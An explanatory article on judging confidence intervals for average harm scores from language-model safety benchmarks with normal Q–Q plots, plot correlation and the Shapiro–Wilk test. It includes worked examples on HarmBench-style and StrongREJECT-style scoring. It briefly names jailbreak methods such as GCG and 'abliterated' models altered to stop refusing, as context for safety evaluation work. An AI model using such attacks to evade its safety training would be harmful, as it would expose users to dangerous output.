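# Normal Q–Q plots as a check on confidence intervals for average AI safety scores

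## What does a confidence interval around an average safety score assume?

A normal Q–Q plot is a graph that compares a set of numbers with the normal distribution, the symmetric bell curve. The points fall close to a straight line if the numbers follow that distribution and bend away from the line if they don't. Analysts in many fields look at this plot before they trust a confidence interval, the "plus or minus" range around an average. AI safety researchers often compute such averages by sending a language model a few hundred harmful requests and scoring each response. They report the mean score, sometimes with an interval around it. The interval depends on assumptions about more than the shape of the scores, so the plot can check only some of them.

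### From prompts to scores

A safety evaluation starts from a list of prompts, such as requests for help with a crime. Often an attack algorithm first rewrites each prompt to get past the model's safety training. The model then answers the prompt, and a judge grades the answer. *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* (Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues, 2025) describes the judge as a function that maps a response to a success flag of 0 or 1, or to a score between 0 and 1. Some evaluations use ratings from 1 to 5 instead. The judge is sometimes a person but more often a second language model trained on human gradings. The number the judge gives to one response is the per-prompt score.

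One evaluation can produce both kinds of score. In *Beyond Average Safety* (2026), a paper on fine-tuning, a model responds to 700 harmful prompts, and a moderation classifier gives each response a probability for every category of harm. The largest of these probabilities is the prompt's harm score. The headline figure is the share of prompts with a score above 0.4, so every score becomes a 0 or a 1 before averaging.

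The 700 prompts matter mainly because they stand in for similar requests that nobody has typed yet, and a developer wants to know how the model will behave on those. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, makes this explicit by assuming that the questions are drawn at random from an infinite, unseen "super-population" of questions. The observed average is then an estimate of μ, the mean score over that whole population.

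The right interval depends on what the average is meant to estimate. *New Report*, a February 2026 announcement from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is performance on the fixed questions in the test set, from generalized accuracy, which is performance across the wider universe of similar questions. The usual interval is valid for generalized accuracy. It is too wide for benchmark accuracy because it includes uncertainty about which questions were selected, even though the questions are fixed.

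### The interval and its parts

Ten invented scores will do for the definitions. Suppose a model's responses to ten harmful prompts get harm scores of 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.9. Their mean, x̄, is 0.15. The standard deviation, s, measures how far the scores typically lie from the mean:

s = √[ Σ(xᵢ − x̄)² / (n − 1) ]

Here xᵢ is the score on prompt i and n is the number of prompts. For the ten scores, s is about 0.28. Dividing s by √n gives the standard error, about 0.09, which estimates how much the average would vary if the researcher repeatedly drew fresh sets of ten prompts. Because of the square root, the researcher needs four times as many prompts to halve the standard error.

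The confidence interval is

x̄ ± t × s/√n

and the remaining symbol, t, is a multiplier that depends on n and on the level of confidence. In 1908 Student, in *The Probable Error of a Mean*, worked out the distribution behind it. (Student was the pen name of William Sealy Gosset.) Until then experimenters had taken the multiplier from the normal curve, as if s were the true spread of the population, and with few observations s is only a rough guess. For samples of ten, the normal tables gave odds of about 7,000 to 1 that the true mean lies no more than 1.3 sample standard deviations above the sample mean. Student put the real odds at about 550 to 1. His t distribution is also bell-shaped but has more probability far from the centre. For 95% confidence, a table from IUPAC, the international chemistry union, gives a multiplier of 2.26 for ten observations and 2.06 for 25, and the value settles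 at 1.96 as n grows. Miller uses 1.96 throughout.

The interval for the ten scores is 0.15 ± 0.20, or −0.05 to 0.35. Harm scores cannot be negative, so the interval includes impossible averages.

The 95% describes the procedure that produces the interval. If a researcher repeated the evaluation many times with fresh prompts and computed an interval each time, the share of intervals that contain μ would be the coverage. A 95% interval should have 95% coverage. If its coverage is only 88%, it misses μ 12% of the time instead of 5%.

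The mean and standard deviation completely determine a normal distribution. About 68% of its values lie within one standard deviation of the mean, and 95% lie within 1.96. Skewness, the average of ((xᵢ − x̄)/s)³, measures how lopsided a distribution is. It is zero for a symmetric distribution and positive when the long tail is on the high side. The ten scores have a skewness of about 1.8, all of it due to the single score of 0.9. A distribution has a heavy tail when extreme values are more common than in a normal distribution with the same spread.

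### Normal scores or a normal average

There are two ways to justify this mean-based interval. One is to assume that the scores are independent draws from a normal distribution. Then (x̄ − μ)/(s/√n) follows the t distribution exactly, and the interval has exactly 95% coverage even when n is as small as 2. This assumption fails for scores that can only be 0 or 1.

The other justification is the central limit theorem. The average of a sufficiently large sample is approximately normal regardless of the distribution of the original population (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025, *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*). Sawada (2021), in *Conditions of the Central-Limit Theorem Are Rarely Satisfied in Empirical Psychological Studies*, lists the conditions as random sampling and a population whose variance (the square of its standard deviation) is finite and not zero. He adds that the theorem describes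 a sample size going to infinity, so with any real sample the normal curve is an approximation. Scores with a floor and a ceiling always have finite variance, but samples with zero variance do occur in practice. If a model refuses every prompt in a small test set, its scores are identical, so s is zero and the interval has no width.

This second argument requires the average to be normally distributed, but the scores themselves can have any shape. In an example from Beyer and colleagues, an attack succeeds on 75 of 150 prompts, so the scores are 75 zeros and 75 ones, which is far from a bell curve. The mean-based interval still runs from 0.42 to 0.58. That is practically the same as the Clopper–Pearson interval, 0.417 to 0.583, which is calculated from the exact probabilities of each possible count of successes and doesn't assume a bell curve.

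People often confuse the distribution of individual scores with the distribution of their average. *Most Neuroscience Data Is Not Normally Distributed*, a January 2026 paper, describes investigators who apply the central limit theorem to individual data points, citing a textbook rule that 30 observations are enough. The paper also objects that samples of 50 or even 100 can still fail to look normal. That is true but irrelevant to an average. A larger sample shows the skew in the scores more clearly but doesn't remove it. The skewness of the average does shrink as n grows, because it equals the skewness of the scores divided by √n.

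The average of a very skewed population can stay skewed even in fairly large samples, because its skewness shrinks only in proportion to 1/√n. In *The Importance of the Normality Assumption in Large Public Health Data Sets*, Lumley, Diehr and colleagues (2002) treated the yearly medical costs of 6,918 people as a population and drew 1,000 random samples at each of several sizes. The costs had a skewness of 8.8. With about 65 people per sample, the researchers judged the averages to be close to normal, although by the √n rule their skewness should still have been around 1.1. The 95% intervals contained the true mean in only 88.5% of samples, compared with 94.9% when each sample had about 649 people. Part of the shortfall comes from s, the sample standard deviation. A sample that misses the few very expensive patients has both a mean that is too low and a standard deviation that is too small,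 so the interval is centred too low and is too narrow to compensate. Student showed that the mean and standard deviation have no such link in samples from a normal population.

A Q–Q plot of the data displays the n individual scores from one evaluation. It can't show the distribution of their average, because one evaluation yields only one average. The plot therefore bears directly on only the first justification. For the second, the analyst has to infer the likely shape of the average's distribution from n and the shape of the scores.

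### What no plot of the scores can check

Statisticians who advise researchers tend to treat normality as a minor concern. The University of Melbourne's *Worried about Normality?* says it is often the assumption people worry about most, though it matters least when there are enough observations. Having more observations does not make the other assumptions behind an average safety score less important.

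One assumption is that the prompts are independent. The standard error s/√n counts every prompt as new information, but prompts that share a template partly repeat each other. Beyer and colleagues point to HarmfulQA, a set of 1,920 prompts in which one question form, about using cultural studies for some harmful end, appears 20 times. A model that refuses one of these will probably refuse the rest. A Q–Q plot doesn't show this dependence because it sorts the scores by size, which discards the information about which prompts belong together.

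The prompts must also represent the population that the average is meant to describe. Researchers write or collect safety prompts rather than drawing them at random from everything users might type, and according to Beyer and colleagues, the common sets consist mostly of short, single-turn requests in English. Researchers then often run only part of a set and may not record how they chose that part. Even a correctly calculated interval around the average of such a sample describes only requests like those in the sample.

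The interval also assumes that the judge labels responses correctly. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compares language-model judges with 6,442 human-verified labels and finds that, on responses to adversarial attacks, the judges do on average only slightly better than chance. Such errors can change a study's conclusion. Beyer and colleagues re-examined a published comparison of two 2024 models, OpenAI's o1 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on 313 harmful prompts. The automated judge rated 87.5% of o1's responses and 78.9% of Claude's as safe. If the models were equally safe, a gap at least that large would arise by chance about 0.4% of the time. Human graders rated 92% and 90% as safe, and a gap at least that large would arise by chance 38% of the time. A larger sample would not have corrected the judge's errors, and a Q–Q plot would not have revealed them, because incorrect labels are recorded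 as zeros and ones, just as correct labels are.

### Error bars in AI evaluation

Interest in these assumptions is recent because the intervals are. When Miller, a researcher at Anthropic, published his paper in November 2024, the custom was to print the highest score in bold and leave it there. He named two exceptions: Chatbot Arena, which ranks models by human votes, and the technical report on the Llama 3 models. He made five recommendations:

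- compute standard errors from the central limit theorem;
- adjust them when questions come in related groups;
- reduce noise by sampling several answers to each question, or by using the model's own probabilities for its answers;
- compare two models question by question;
- work out in advance whether the test set is large enough to detect the difference of interest.

In his worked example, detecting a difference of three percentage points with 80% probability takes 969 questions, and he concluded that new evaluations should have at least 1,000. He also thought that ordinary cases don't need the bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by resampling the observed scores, because the central limit theorem covers any scores with finite variance "and a large number of questions". Bowyer and colleagues wrote their reply about test sets with few questions.

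Practice has changed since then, though not everywhere. *ShallowDefend* (2026), a paper on defending models in long conversations, repeats its full main results table with 95% intervals, including a t interval over 160 scores from a conversation benchmark. But Arawjo (2026), in *Why AI developers should use confidence intervals, not standard errors*, reports that only 16% of 445 benchmark papers ran any statistical test. He finds that when AI companies do draw error bars, they usually draw one standard error on each side, which corresponds to about 68% confidence but which readers mistake for near certainty. *Why AI Evaluations Need Error Bars*, a 2026 conference blog post, also describes adoption as uneven.

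Most safety test sets have far fewer than 1,000 prompts. Beyer and colleagues put the usual size at 100 to 500. HarmBench has 400, StrongREJECT 313 and JBB-Behaviors 100, and published evaluations have used subsets of 159, 50 and even 40. The main reason is the amount of computation required. GCG, an attack that searches for a string of text that will make a model comply, needs 256,000 passes through the model for each prompt at its default settings. Another reason is the need for expert labour. Bowyer and colleagues cite a legal test set of 510 contracts that cost an estimated $2 million to label, and specialised safety questions need experts too. Some people defend small sets, and Beyer and colleagues agree that 50 prompts are enough to show that an attack works when it succeeds on nearly every prompt.

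The choice between the two justifications matters most for an average over 40 or 100 prompts, because the sample may be too small for the central limit theorem to make the average close to normal, and the scores themselves may be far from normal. An analyst may not be able to tell from those scores whether the interval holds. Student assumed a normal population because he thought the assumption was usually so nearly right that a small sample would give "no real information" about how the population departed from it. He also thought that only a very extreme departure would cause serious error. He tested his curves on the heights and finger lengths of 3,000 criminals, which he wrote on pieces of cardboard, shuffled and drew in samples of four. Both measurements were close to normal, so they were a much easier test than harm scores from a model that refuses most requests.

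## How is a normal Q–Q plot drawn and read?

A normal Q–Q plot compares the sorted scores with the values expected in a normal sample of the same size. It pairs the smallest score with the average smallest value in such samples, the second smallest score with the average second smallest value, and so on. "Q–Q" stands for quantile–quantile. A quantile is the value below which a given share of a distribution lies, so the median is the 0.5 quantile.

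Before computers, people made the same comparison on normal probability paper, graph paper with one axis stretched so that normal data form a straight line. In 1954, Chernoff and Lieberman published an article on its use. In *Application of Equal Local Levels to Improve Q-Q Plot Testing Bands*, Weine, McPeek and Abney (2021) credit the Q–Q plot to a 1968 paper by Wilk and Gnanadesikan. Statistical software now draws one with a single command, but programs differ in where they place the points and which line they add, and these differences are visible with only ten scores.

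### Ten harm scores, step by step

Suppose a judge gives a model's responses to ten prompts the harm scores 0.02, 0.03, 0.05, 0.05, 0.08, 0.10, 0.12, 0.18, 0.35 and 0.90. These are invented, like the ten scores that served earlier to define the interval, but none of them is zero, so the individual points are easier to follow. An analyst draws the plot in four steps:

1. Sort the scores from smallest to largest. The sorted scores are the order statistics, and x₍ᵢ₎ is the one at rank i.
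2. Give rank i the position pᵢ = (i − 3/8)/(n + 1/4), a share between 0 and 1. With ten scores, rank 1 gets 0.625/10.25, or 0.061.
3. Convert each position into a normal quantile, zᵢ = Φ⁻¹(pᵢ). The function Φ⁻¹ returns the value below which that share of the standard normal distribution lies, meaning the normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. About 6.1% of it lies below −1.55, so z₁ is −1.55.
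4. Plot a point for each rank, with zᵢ on the horizontal axis and x₍ᵢ₎ on the vertical axis.

The table shows the result. Its last two columns give the heights of two common reference lines at each point.

| Rank | Score | Position | Normal quantile | Quartile line | Mean–SD line |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.02 | 0.061 | −1.55 | −0.02 | −0.23 |
| 2 | 0.03 | 0.159 | −1.00 | 0.02 | −0.08 |
| 3 | 0.05 | 0.256 | −0.66 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
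| 4 | 0.05 | 0.354 | −0.38 | 0.08 | 0.09 |
| 5 | 0.08 | 0.451 | −0.12 | 0.10 | 0.16 |
| 6 | 0.10 | 0.549 | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.22 |
| 7 | 0.12 | 0.646 | 0.38 | 0.14 | 0.29 |
| 8 | 0.18 | 0.744 | 0.66 | 0.16 | 0.36 |
| 9 | 0.35 | 0.841 | 1.00 | 0.19 | 0.46 |
| 10 | 0.90 | 0.939 | 1.55 | 0.24 | 0.60 |

The scores determine only the heights of the points. The horizontal coordinates depend only on the number of scores, n, so any ten scores have the same ten horizontal coordinates, from −1.55 to 1.55.

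These scores have a mean of 0.188 and a standard deviation of 0.268. The 95% interval, calculated as before, is 0.188 ± 0.192, or −0.004 to 0.380. Its lower end is again an impossible average, though it is only slightly below zero. An analyst who rounded to two decimals would report it as 0.00 and might not notice the problem.

### Where the positions come from

The reason normal data form a straight line is short. A score from a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ can be written as μ + σZ, where Z comes from the standard normal distribution. Multiplying by σ and adding μ doesn't change the order of the values, so the expected score at rank i is

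E[x₍ᵢ₎] = μ + σmᵢ

where mᵢ is the expected value at rank i in a sample of n from the standard normal distribution. If the analyst plots the scores against the mᵢ, they scatter around a line with intercept μ and slope σ. The values μ and σ need not be known in advance, which makes the plot convenient: it checks the shape of the distribution without first fixing its centre or spread.

The mᵢ have no simple formula, and the obvious approximations don't work well. The position i/n gives the largest score a share of 1, and the corresponding normal quantile is infinite. The position i/(n + 1) is better justified because it is the average share of the distribution that lies below the score at rank i. For the largest of ten scores, that share is 10/11, or 0.909, which converts to a quantile of 1.34. This is too low, since the expected largest value in a standard normal sample of ten is 1.54.

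The gap arises because Φ⁻¹ is curved. Near the top of the distribution, the quantile rises faster and faster as the share approaches 1. Across repeated samples, a share above 0.909 therefore raises the quantile by more than a share equally far below 0.909 lowers it, so the average of the quantiles is higher than the quantile of the average share. At the bottom of the distribution, Φ⁻¹ curves the other way, so the average of the quantiles is lower.

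In 1958 Gunnar Blom proposed subtracting 3/8 from the rank and adding 1/4 to n, which moves the outer positions outward by about the right amount. For the largest of ten values, the position becomes 0.939 and the quantile 1.547, within 0.01 of the exact expected value. In *Normal Probability Plots and Tests for Normality*, Ryan and Joiner (1976) compared the approximate and exact values for samples of 20. For the largest value, the approximation was 1.8683 and the exact figure 1.8675, and every pair differed by less than 0.005.

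Most of the alternatives belong to one family, (i − a)/(n + 1 − 2a), and differ only in the offset a. The statistical language R uses 3/8 for up to ten scores and 1/2 for more, a choice that R Documentation's *ppoints* tentatively attributes to Blom's results. Scott's *Quantile-Quantile (q-q) Plots* teaches the method with an offset of 1/2, which divides the distribution into n slices of equal probability and puts each score at the middle of its slice. The formula in TIBCO's *Normal Probability Plots* is equivalent to an offset of 1/3. NIST's *Normal Probability Plot* plots the scores against the medians of the normal order statistics instead of their means, using an approximation that James Filliben published in 1975.

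For the largest of ten scores, these rules give horizontal coordinates between 1.50 and 1.64. The coordinates of the middle points hardly differ between rules. Two programs can therefore place the end points slightly differently for the same data, but no choice of offset would straighten the plot of these ten scores.

### Which line to draw

The reference line matters more than the offset. A program can draw the line in several ways, which look quite different when the scores are skewed.

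By default, R draws a line through the first and third quartiles, according to R Documentation's *Quantile-Quantile Plots*. A quarter of the scores lie below the first quartile and three quarters below the third. Weine and colleagues note that using this line is equivalent to estimating the mean as the midpoint of the two quartiles and the standard deviation as 0.7413 times the distance between them. The factor is 1/1.349 because the quartiles of a normal distribution are 1.349 standard deviations apart. For the ten scores, R calculates quartiles of 0.05 and 0.165, so the line is 0.1075 + 0.085z.

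Scott instead uses the line x̄ + s × z, where x̄ is the sample mean and s is the sample standard deviation. For these scores the line is 0.188 + 0.268z, which is more than three times as steep. Nearly all of the extra steepness comes from the score of 0.90, which inflates s but doesn't affect the quartiles.

The choice of line affects how extreme the highest scores look. The score of 0.90 lies 0.66 above the quartile line but only 0.30 above the mean–SD line. The score of 0.35 is clearly high against the quartile line, at 0.16 above it, but lies 0.11 below the mean–SD line. An extreme score shifts the mean–SD line towards it, which makes the score look less extreme than it is. The quartile line is therefore usually better for finding departures from normality in the tails.

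The mean–SD line is still useful because it shows the normal distribution described by the x̄ and s used in the confidence interval. Here, the lowest score in a sample of ten from that distribution would average −0.23, which no judge can give.

The Python library statsmodels offers both lines, as well as an ordinary regression line and a 45-degree line. The 45-degree line makes sense only after the analyst has standardised the scores by subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation. A comparison on the blog rdoodles (2020) includes a robust regression line, which gives less weight to points far from the rest. Analysts should say which line a published plot uses, since readers can't always tell from the picture.

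### Why each departure has its shape

All the common patterns follow from the spacing between neighbouring points. The horizontal distance between two neighbouring points is fixed by n alone, and the vertical distance is the gap between their scores. The plot is therefore flat where the scores are closer together than normal scores would be, and steep where they are farther apart.

A long right tail bends the points into a convex curve, which gets steeper from left to right. In the example, ranks 1 and 2 are 0.55 apart on the horizontal axis, and so are ranks 9 and 10. The two lowest scores differ by 0.01 and the two highest by 0.55, so the slope rises from about 0.02 at the left end to about 1 at the right. The points start above the quartile line, fall below it in the middle and end far above it. DePaul University's *Normal Plots* describes the low values as nearer to the centre than they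 would be in normal data, and the high values as farther away. The left end of the plot is above the line because the lowest scores are higher than they would be in normal data, so the skew shows at both ends and not only on the side with the long tail. A long left tail gives the opposite curve, steep at first and then flat.

If both tails are heavy, the gaps between scores widen towards both ends, so the left end of the plot drops below the line and the right end rises above it. Very few points can be affected. When Scott plotted 1,000 values drawn from a Student t distribution, the points followed the line closely except for the last dozen or so at each end. If both tails are shorter than normal, the left end lies above the line and the right end below it.

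An outlier appears as one point detached from an otherwise straight row. The score of 0.90 is detached, but the other nine points curve upward through 0.18 and 0.35, so a long tail fits the plot better than nine normal scores and one stray. This matters in a safety evaluation because a stray score might be an error by the judge, which a person can check by reading the response, while a long tail suggests that fresh prompts would produce more scores like 0.90.

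When scores fall into two groups, the plot has a flat run, a steep stretch and another flat run. For example, a model might score around 0.1 when it refuses and around 0.9 when it complies. The scores within each group are close together, so their points form the flat runs. The plot has a visible gap if no scores fall between the groups, and the points form an S if some do. The textbook chapter *Is It Normal?* shows such an S for the combined petal lengths of three iris species.

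The S is harder to interpret than the convex curve, because short tails also make the ends of the plot flatter than the middle. Scott gives the example of grade averages for 105 computer science students, about 20% of whom formed a separate cluster around a C. The Q–Q plot was plainly not straight, but the histogram made the second cluster obvious. An analyst who finds an S in harm scores should draw a histogram before interpreting it.

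The points can also form a staircase, which SAS's *Interpretation of Quantile-Quantile and Probability Plots* associates with rounded or discrete data. The two scores of 0.05 in the example form a single small step.

### Check the axes first

These descriptions assume that the scores are on the vertical axis. TIBCO's Statistica puts the normal quantiles there instead, and R does the same if the user sets the datax option. Swapping the axes reflects the plot across its diagonal, so a straight line stays straight but curves bend the opposite way.

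| Scores | Scores on the vertical axis | Scores on the horizontal axis |
|---|---|---|
| Long right tail | Curve gets steeper to the right | Curve gets flatter to the right |
| Long left tail | Curve gets flatter to the right | Curve gets steeper to the right |
| Heavy tails | Left end below the line, right end above | Left end above the line, right end below |
| Short tails | Left end above the line, right end below | Left end below the line, right end above |
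| Two groups | Flat, steep, flat | Steep, flat, steep |
| One high outlier | Last point far above the line | Last point far to the right, below the line |

The mistake is easy to make because each reversed curve is also correct for some other kind of data. Someone who misreads the axes will mistake a long right tail for a long left one, and conclude that a model gave a few unusually safe responses when it gave a few unusually harmful ones. Readers can usually tell the axes apart by their numbers, since harm scores run from 0 to 1, whereas normal quantiles are centred on zero and run from about −3 to 3 for a few hundred prompts.

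### One number for straightness

Judging straightness by eye takes practice, and two people can disagree about the same plot. Ryan and Joiner show a plot of the IQ scores of 70 students that curves noticeably at both ends and might worry a beginner. Plots as curved as that turn up fairly often with normal data. They suggest calculating the correlation between the two coordinates of the points, a measure that Filliben also developed and published in 1975. Because the normal quantiles add up to zero, the formula is short:

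r = Σ zᵢx₍ᵢ₎ / √[ Σ zᵢ² × Σ (xᵢ − x̄)² ]

If the points lie exactly on a line, r is 1. The IQ scores had a correlation of 0.990. For the ten harm scores, the numerator is 1.795 and the denominator is 2.272, so r is 0.79. Filliben's medians also give 0.79.

A correlation of 0.79 is very low for a Q–Q plot, though it would be high in most research. Both sets of numbers are in ascending order, so r can never be negative. With ten scores it can't fall below about 0.58, the value when nine scores are equal and the tenth is higher. To judge whether 0.79 is too low for normal data, an analyst can compare it with the correlations of simulated normal samples. According to NIST's *Critical Values of the Normal PPCC Distribution* (PPCC stands for probability plot correlation coefficient), only 5% of normal samples of ten have a correlation below 0.9173, and only 1% have one below 0.8765. Ryan and Joiner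 ran their own simulations and got 0.9180 and 0.8804. The correlation for the ten harm scores is below both 1% values, so the analyst can reject the idea that the scores came from a normal distribution.

The correlation also helps to distinguish a long tail from a single outlier. If the analyst leaves out the score of 0.90 and redraws the plot for the other nine, r rises to 0.89, which is still below the 5% critical value of 0.9115 for nine scores, so the departure from normality doesn't depend on that one response. This check doesn't justify deleting the score, since the most harmful response is the most important one to count in a safety evaluation.

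Ryan and Joiner preferred to ask how non-normal a population is and "How much is the non-normality going to hurt?" They thought "Is the population normal?" was usually the wrong question, because no real population is exactly normal. The correlation addresses only how non-normal the population is. In very large samples, it approaches a value that depends on the population's shape. This value is 0.977 for a uniform distribution, where all values in a range are equally likely, and 0.9025 for an exponential distribution, which has a long right tail. For the t distribution with three degrees of freedom, which is symmetric with heavy tails, Ryan and Joiner give 0.9082.

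The last two values of r are almost the same, although one distribution is skewed and the other is symmetric, a difference that is obvious on the plot. This difference matters for an average over few prompts, because the average has a skewed distribution only if the population does. The plot is therefore more useful than r, and reporting r alone leaves out that information.

### The Shapiro–Wilk test

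Many analysts never calculate this correlation but do run the Shapiro–Wilk test, a standard test of normality that Samuel Shapiro and Martin Wilk introduced in 1965. The two are close relatives. The Shapiro–Wilk statistic is

W = (Σ aᵢx₍ᵢ₎)² / Σ (xᵢ − x̄)²

where the aᵢ are fixed coefficients for each sample size. Both parts of the fraction measure spread. The bottom is the sum of squares that goes into the ordinary standard deviation. The top comes from the slope of the best-fitting line on the Q–Q plot, which also estimates σ when the scores are normal. The best fit has to allow for the fact that the largest and smallest scores vary more from sample to sample than the middle ones, and that neighbouring order statistics tend to be high or low together. The aᵢ contain these adjustments.

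If the scores are normal, the two measures of spread agree and W is close to 1. If the points curve, a straight line captures less of the variation in the scores and W falls. For the ten harm scores, the numerator is 0.419 and the denominator is 0.649, so W is about 0.65. This is below 0.842, the 5% critical value in Shapiro and Wilk's table for samples of ten, so this test rejects normality too.

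W is the square of a correlation, with the aᵢ in place of the normal quantiles. Ryan and Joiner say that nobody had previously noted this connection with the plot. When Shapiro and Wilk introduced the test, they used heuristic arguments and simulations to support the claim that non-normal data tend to lower W. Seeing W as a squared correlation makes the reason clear. A later variant, the Shapiro–Francia test, uses the expected order statistics mᵢ as its coefficients and is even closer to the plot correlation.

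For samples of 20, Ryan and Joiner put the Shapiro–Wilk coefficients aᵢ on the same scale as the normal quantiles and found that they agreed to within about 1%, except at the two ends, where the coefficient is 2.09 and the quantile 1.87. The two tests can therefore disagree in borderline cases, mainly because they treat the largest and smallest scores differently. Neither test can establish that scores are normal. Ryan and Joiner warn that a test may not reject normality even when the departure from it is large enough to matter in practice. With few scores, a test often misses such a departure.

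## What do harm and failure scores look like on the plot?

The shape of the plot depends on how the judge scores responses as well as on the model's behaviour. A judge that can only answer 0 or 1 produces two flat runs, and a judge that scores every refusal as zero produces a flat run at the bottom. An analyst can tell without the plot that such scores don't come from a normal distribution, but the plot shows how far they depart from one and in which direction.

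In *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments*, Khan and Hadfield-Menell (2026) compared five popular safety benchmarks, each with a set of harmful prompts and a scorer (a judge model with its instructions and scale). They ran 13 open-source models on all five prompt sets and applied every scorer to every response. The table gives the average score when each benchmark uses its own prompts and scorer. Higher scores mean less safe behaviour. The last column gives the Q–Q plot to expect from that type of score.

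| Benchmark | Possible scores | Average | Expected plot |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmEval | 0 or 1 | 0.568 | Two flat runs, break at −0.17 |
| HEx-PHI | 1 to 5 | 2.508 | Long flat runs at 1 and 5, short steps between |
| JailbreakBench | 0 or 1 | 0.201 | Two flat runs, break at 0.84 |
| StrongREJECT | 0 to 1 | 0.211 | Flat floor, then a rise |
| ForbiddenQuestions | 0 or 1 | 0.974 | Two flat runs, break at −1.94 |

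### Pass/fail scores

Suppose a model fails on 8 of 100 prompts, and each failure scores 1 while every other prompt scores 0. The plot has 92 points at height 0 and 8 points at height 1. The break between them is near 1.41 on the horizontal axis, because 92% of the standard normal distribution lies below 1.41. A second model that fails on a different 8 prompts gets the same plot, because the number of prompts and the number of failures determine every point. The plot therefore gives no information beyond those two numbers.

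The correlation r between the scores and the normal quantiles adds nothing either. In a large sample with failure rate p, it is

r = φ(z) / √[p(1 − p)]

where z is the position of the break and φ(z) is the height of the standard normal curve there. This gives 0.80 when half the prompts fail, 0.58 when 10% fail and 0.35 when 2% fail. A lower r only means that the failure rate is farther from 50%.

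The quartile line can be misleading here. When fewer than a quarter of the prompts fail, both quartiles are 0, so the line runs flat along the bottom of the plot. In the example, 92 of the 100 points lie exactly on the line. The other 8 are all the failures the evaluation was designed to find, but they look like a few outliers from an excellent fit.

### Ratings from 1 to 5

Ratings produce a staircase with up to five steps. The width of each step depends on how many responses got that rating, so the plot shows the same information as a bar chart of the five counts but is harder to read.

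Khan and Hadfield-Menell report that the HEx-PHI ratings cluster at both ends of the scale, although their average, 2.508, is near the middle. As an invented example, suppose 100 responses get 54 ones, 6 twos, 4 threes, 8 fours and 28 fives. The average is 2.5, but only ten responses have a rating of 2 or 3. The plot is flat at 1 as far as 0.10 on the horizontal axis, climbs through three narrow steps, and is flat at 5 from 0.58 onwards.

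The two peaks in the real ratings may come partly from the choice of models. The 13 models include three "abliterated" versions, modified to stop them refusing, and Google's Gemma 2, which was among the safest under every combination of prompts and scorer. Pooling very safe and very unsafe models can produce two peaks even if each model's ratings have only one. An analyst who wants an interval for one model should plot that model's scores alone.

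Researchers often convert ratings to pass or fail before averaging. Khan and Hadfield-Menell count a 4 or 5 as unsafe. Under that rule, 36 of the 100 invented responses would be unsafe, and the staircase on the plot would become two flat runs. The analyst should plot whichever version of the scores goes into the reported average.

### Harm scores between 0 and 1

Harm scores are often zero-inflated, meaning that a large share are exactly zero, usually because the model refused. For example, the ten scores used earlier to define the interval are six zeros, 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.9. The zeros form a flat line from −1.55 to 0.12 on the horizontal axis. The other four points rise, most steeply between the last two. The correlation r is 0.77.

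If the left end of the plot is completely level, the scores there are tied. An ordinary long right tail would still leave a slight slope. The level stretch ends at the normal quantile for the share of zeros, so with 80% zeros it ends at 0.84 on the horizontal axis. Beyond it, the points may rise gradually through mild and moderate harm or jump almost at once to scores near 1, a difference that a refusal rate doesn't show.

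StrongREJECT and JailbreakBench have nearly the same average in the table, but StrongREJECT gives partial scores for how specific and convincing a response is. Any number between 0 and 1 is at least as large as its square, so the variance of these scores can't exceed p(1 − p), the variance of pass/fail scores with the same average p. Miller criticises the Llama 3 report for using this pass/fail formula on fractional scores, which tends to make the intervals too wide.

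Some harm scores don't pile up at zero. The moderation classifier in *Beyond Average Safety* usually gives a refusal a low probability of harm instead of zero. The paper gives quantiles of the 700 harm scores for Qwen-3.5-4B, a small open model, before and after safety training on 5,000 safe responses. These quantiles are enough to sketch both Q–Q plots.

| Share of prompts below | Normal quantile | Score before | Quartile line before | Score after | Quartile line after |
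|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | −1.28 | 0.161 | 0.12 | 0.094 | 0.01 |
| 25% | −0.67 | 0.248 | 0.25 | 0.164 | 0.16 |
| 50% | 0.00 | 0.365 | 0.39 | 0.296 | 0.33 |
| 75% | 0.67 | 0.531 | 0.53 | 0.504 | 0.50 |
| 90% | 1.28 | 0.707 | 0.66 | 0.738 | 0.66 |
| 95% | 1.64 | 0.824 | 0.73 | 0.867 | 0.75 |
| 99% | 2.33 | 0.938 | 0.88 | 0.961 | 0.92 |
| Highest score | 3.19 | 0.984 | 1.06 | 1.000 | 1.14 |

Both sets of scores form the convex curve of a long right tail, except at the very top, where the points fall back below the quartile line. This happens because scores can't exceed 1, but the line continues past it. The points depart from the line much less than in the zero-inflated example, and no part of the curve is flat.

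Safety training made the model safer on most prompts but made its worst scores slightly worse. The median score fell from 0.365 to 0.296, and the share of prompts scoring above 0.4 fell from 43% to 35%, but the 90th and 95th percentiles rose. The Q–Q plots from before and after training cross, which shows both changes, whereas an average combines them into one number.

### Scores near the ceiling

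When most responses are harmful, the plot looks like the zero-inflated one rotated 180 degrees. It rises steeply at the left, where there is a long tail of low scores, and then levels off near 1.

*Beyond Average Safety* gives another example, in which Llama-3.1-8B was fine-tuned on a sentiment task with half the training examples harmful. Without any defence, the model's median harm score reached 0.913, so half the points on a Q–Q plot would lie between 0.913 and 1. The paper reports medians for Llama instead of the 90th percentiles it uses for Qwen, because Llama's higher quantiles are all close to 1 whichever defence is applied.

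The ceiling may be due to the scorer. ForbiddenQuestions' own scorer counts almost any answer as a failure, and it rates 97.4% of responses as unsafe. When Khan and Hadfield-Menell ran the other four scorers on the same responses, the unsafe rate fell to about 45% with StrongREJECT, 35% with HarmEval, 29% with HEx-PHI and 12% with JailbreakBench. The break in the plot moves from −1.94 with the ForbiddenQuestions scorer to 1.17 with the JailbreakBench scorer. An analyst who sees a ceiling should therefore read some of the responses before concluding that the model is unsafe.

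### Scores without a ceiling

Capping a score at 1 limits how long the upper tail can be, but the average can still be low when severe failures are frequent. *Beyond Average Safety* includes a short proof of this. For example, if 11% of prompts have harm scores just above 0.9 and the rest score zero, the average is about 0.1.

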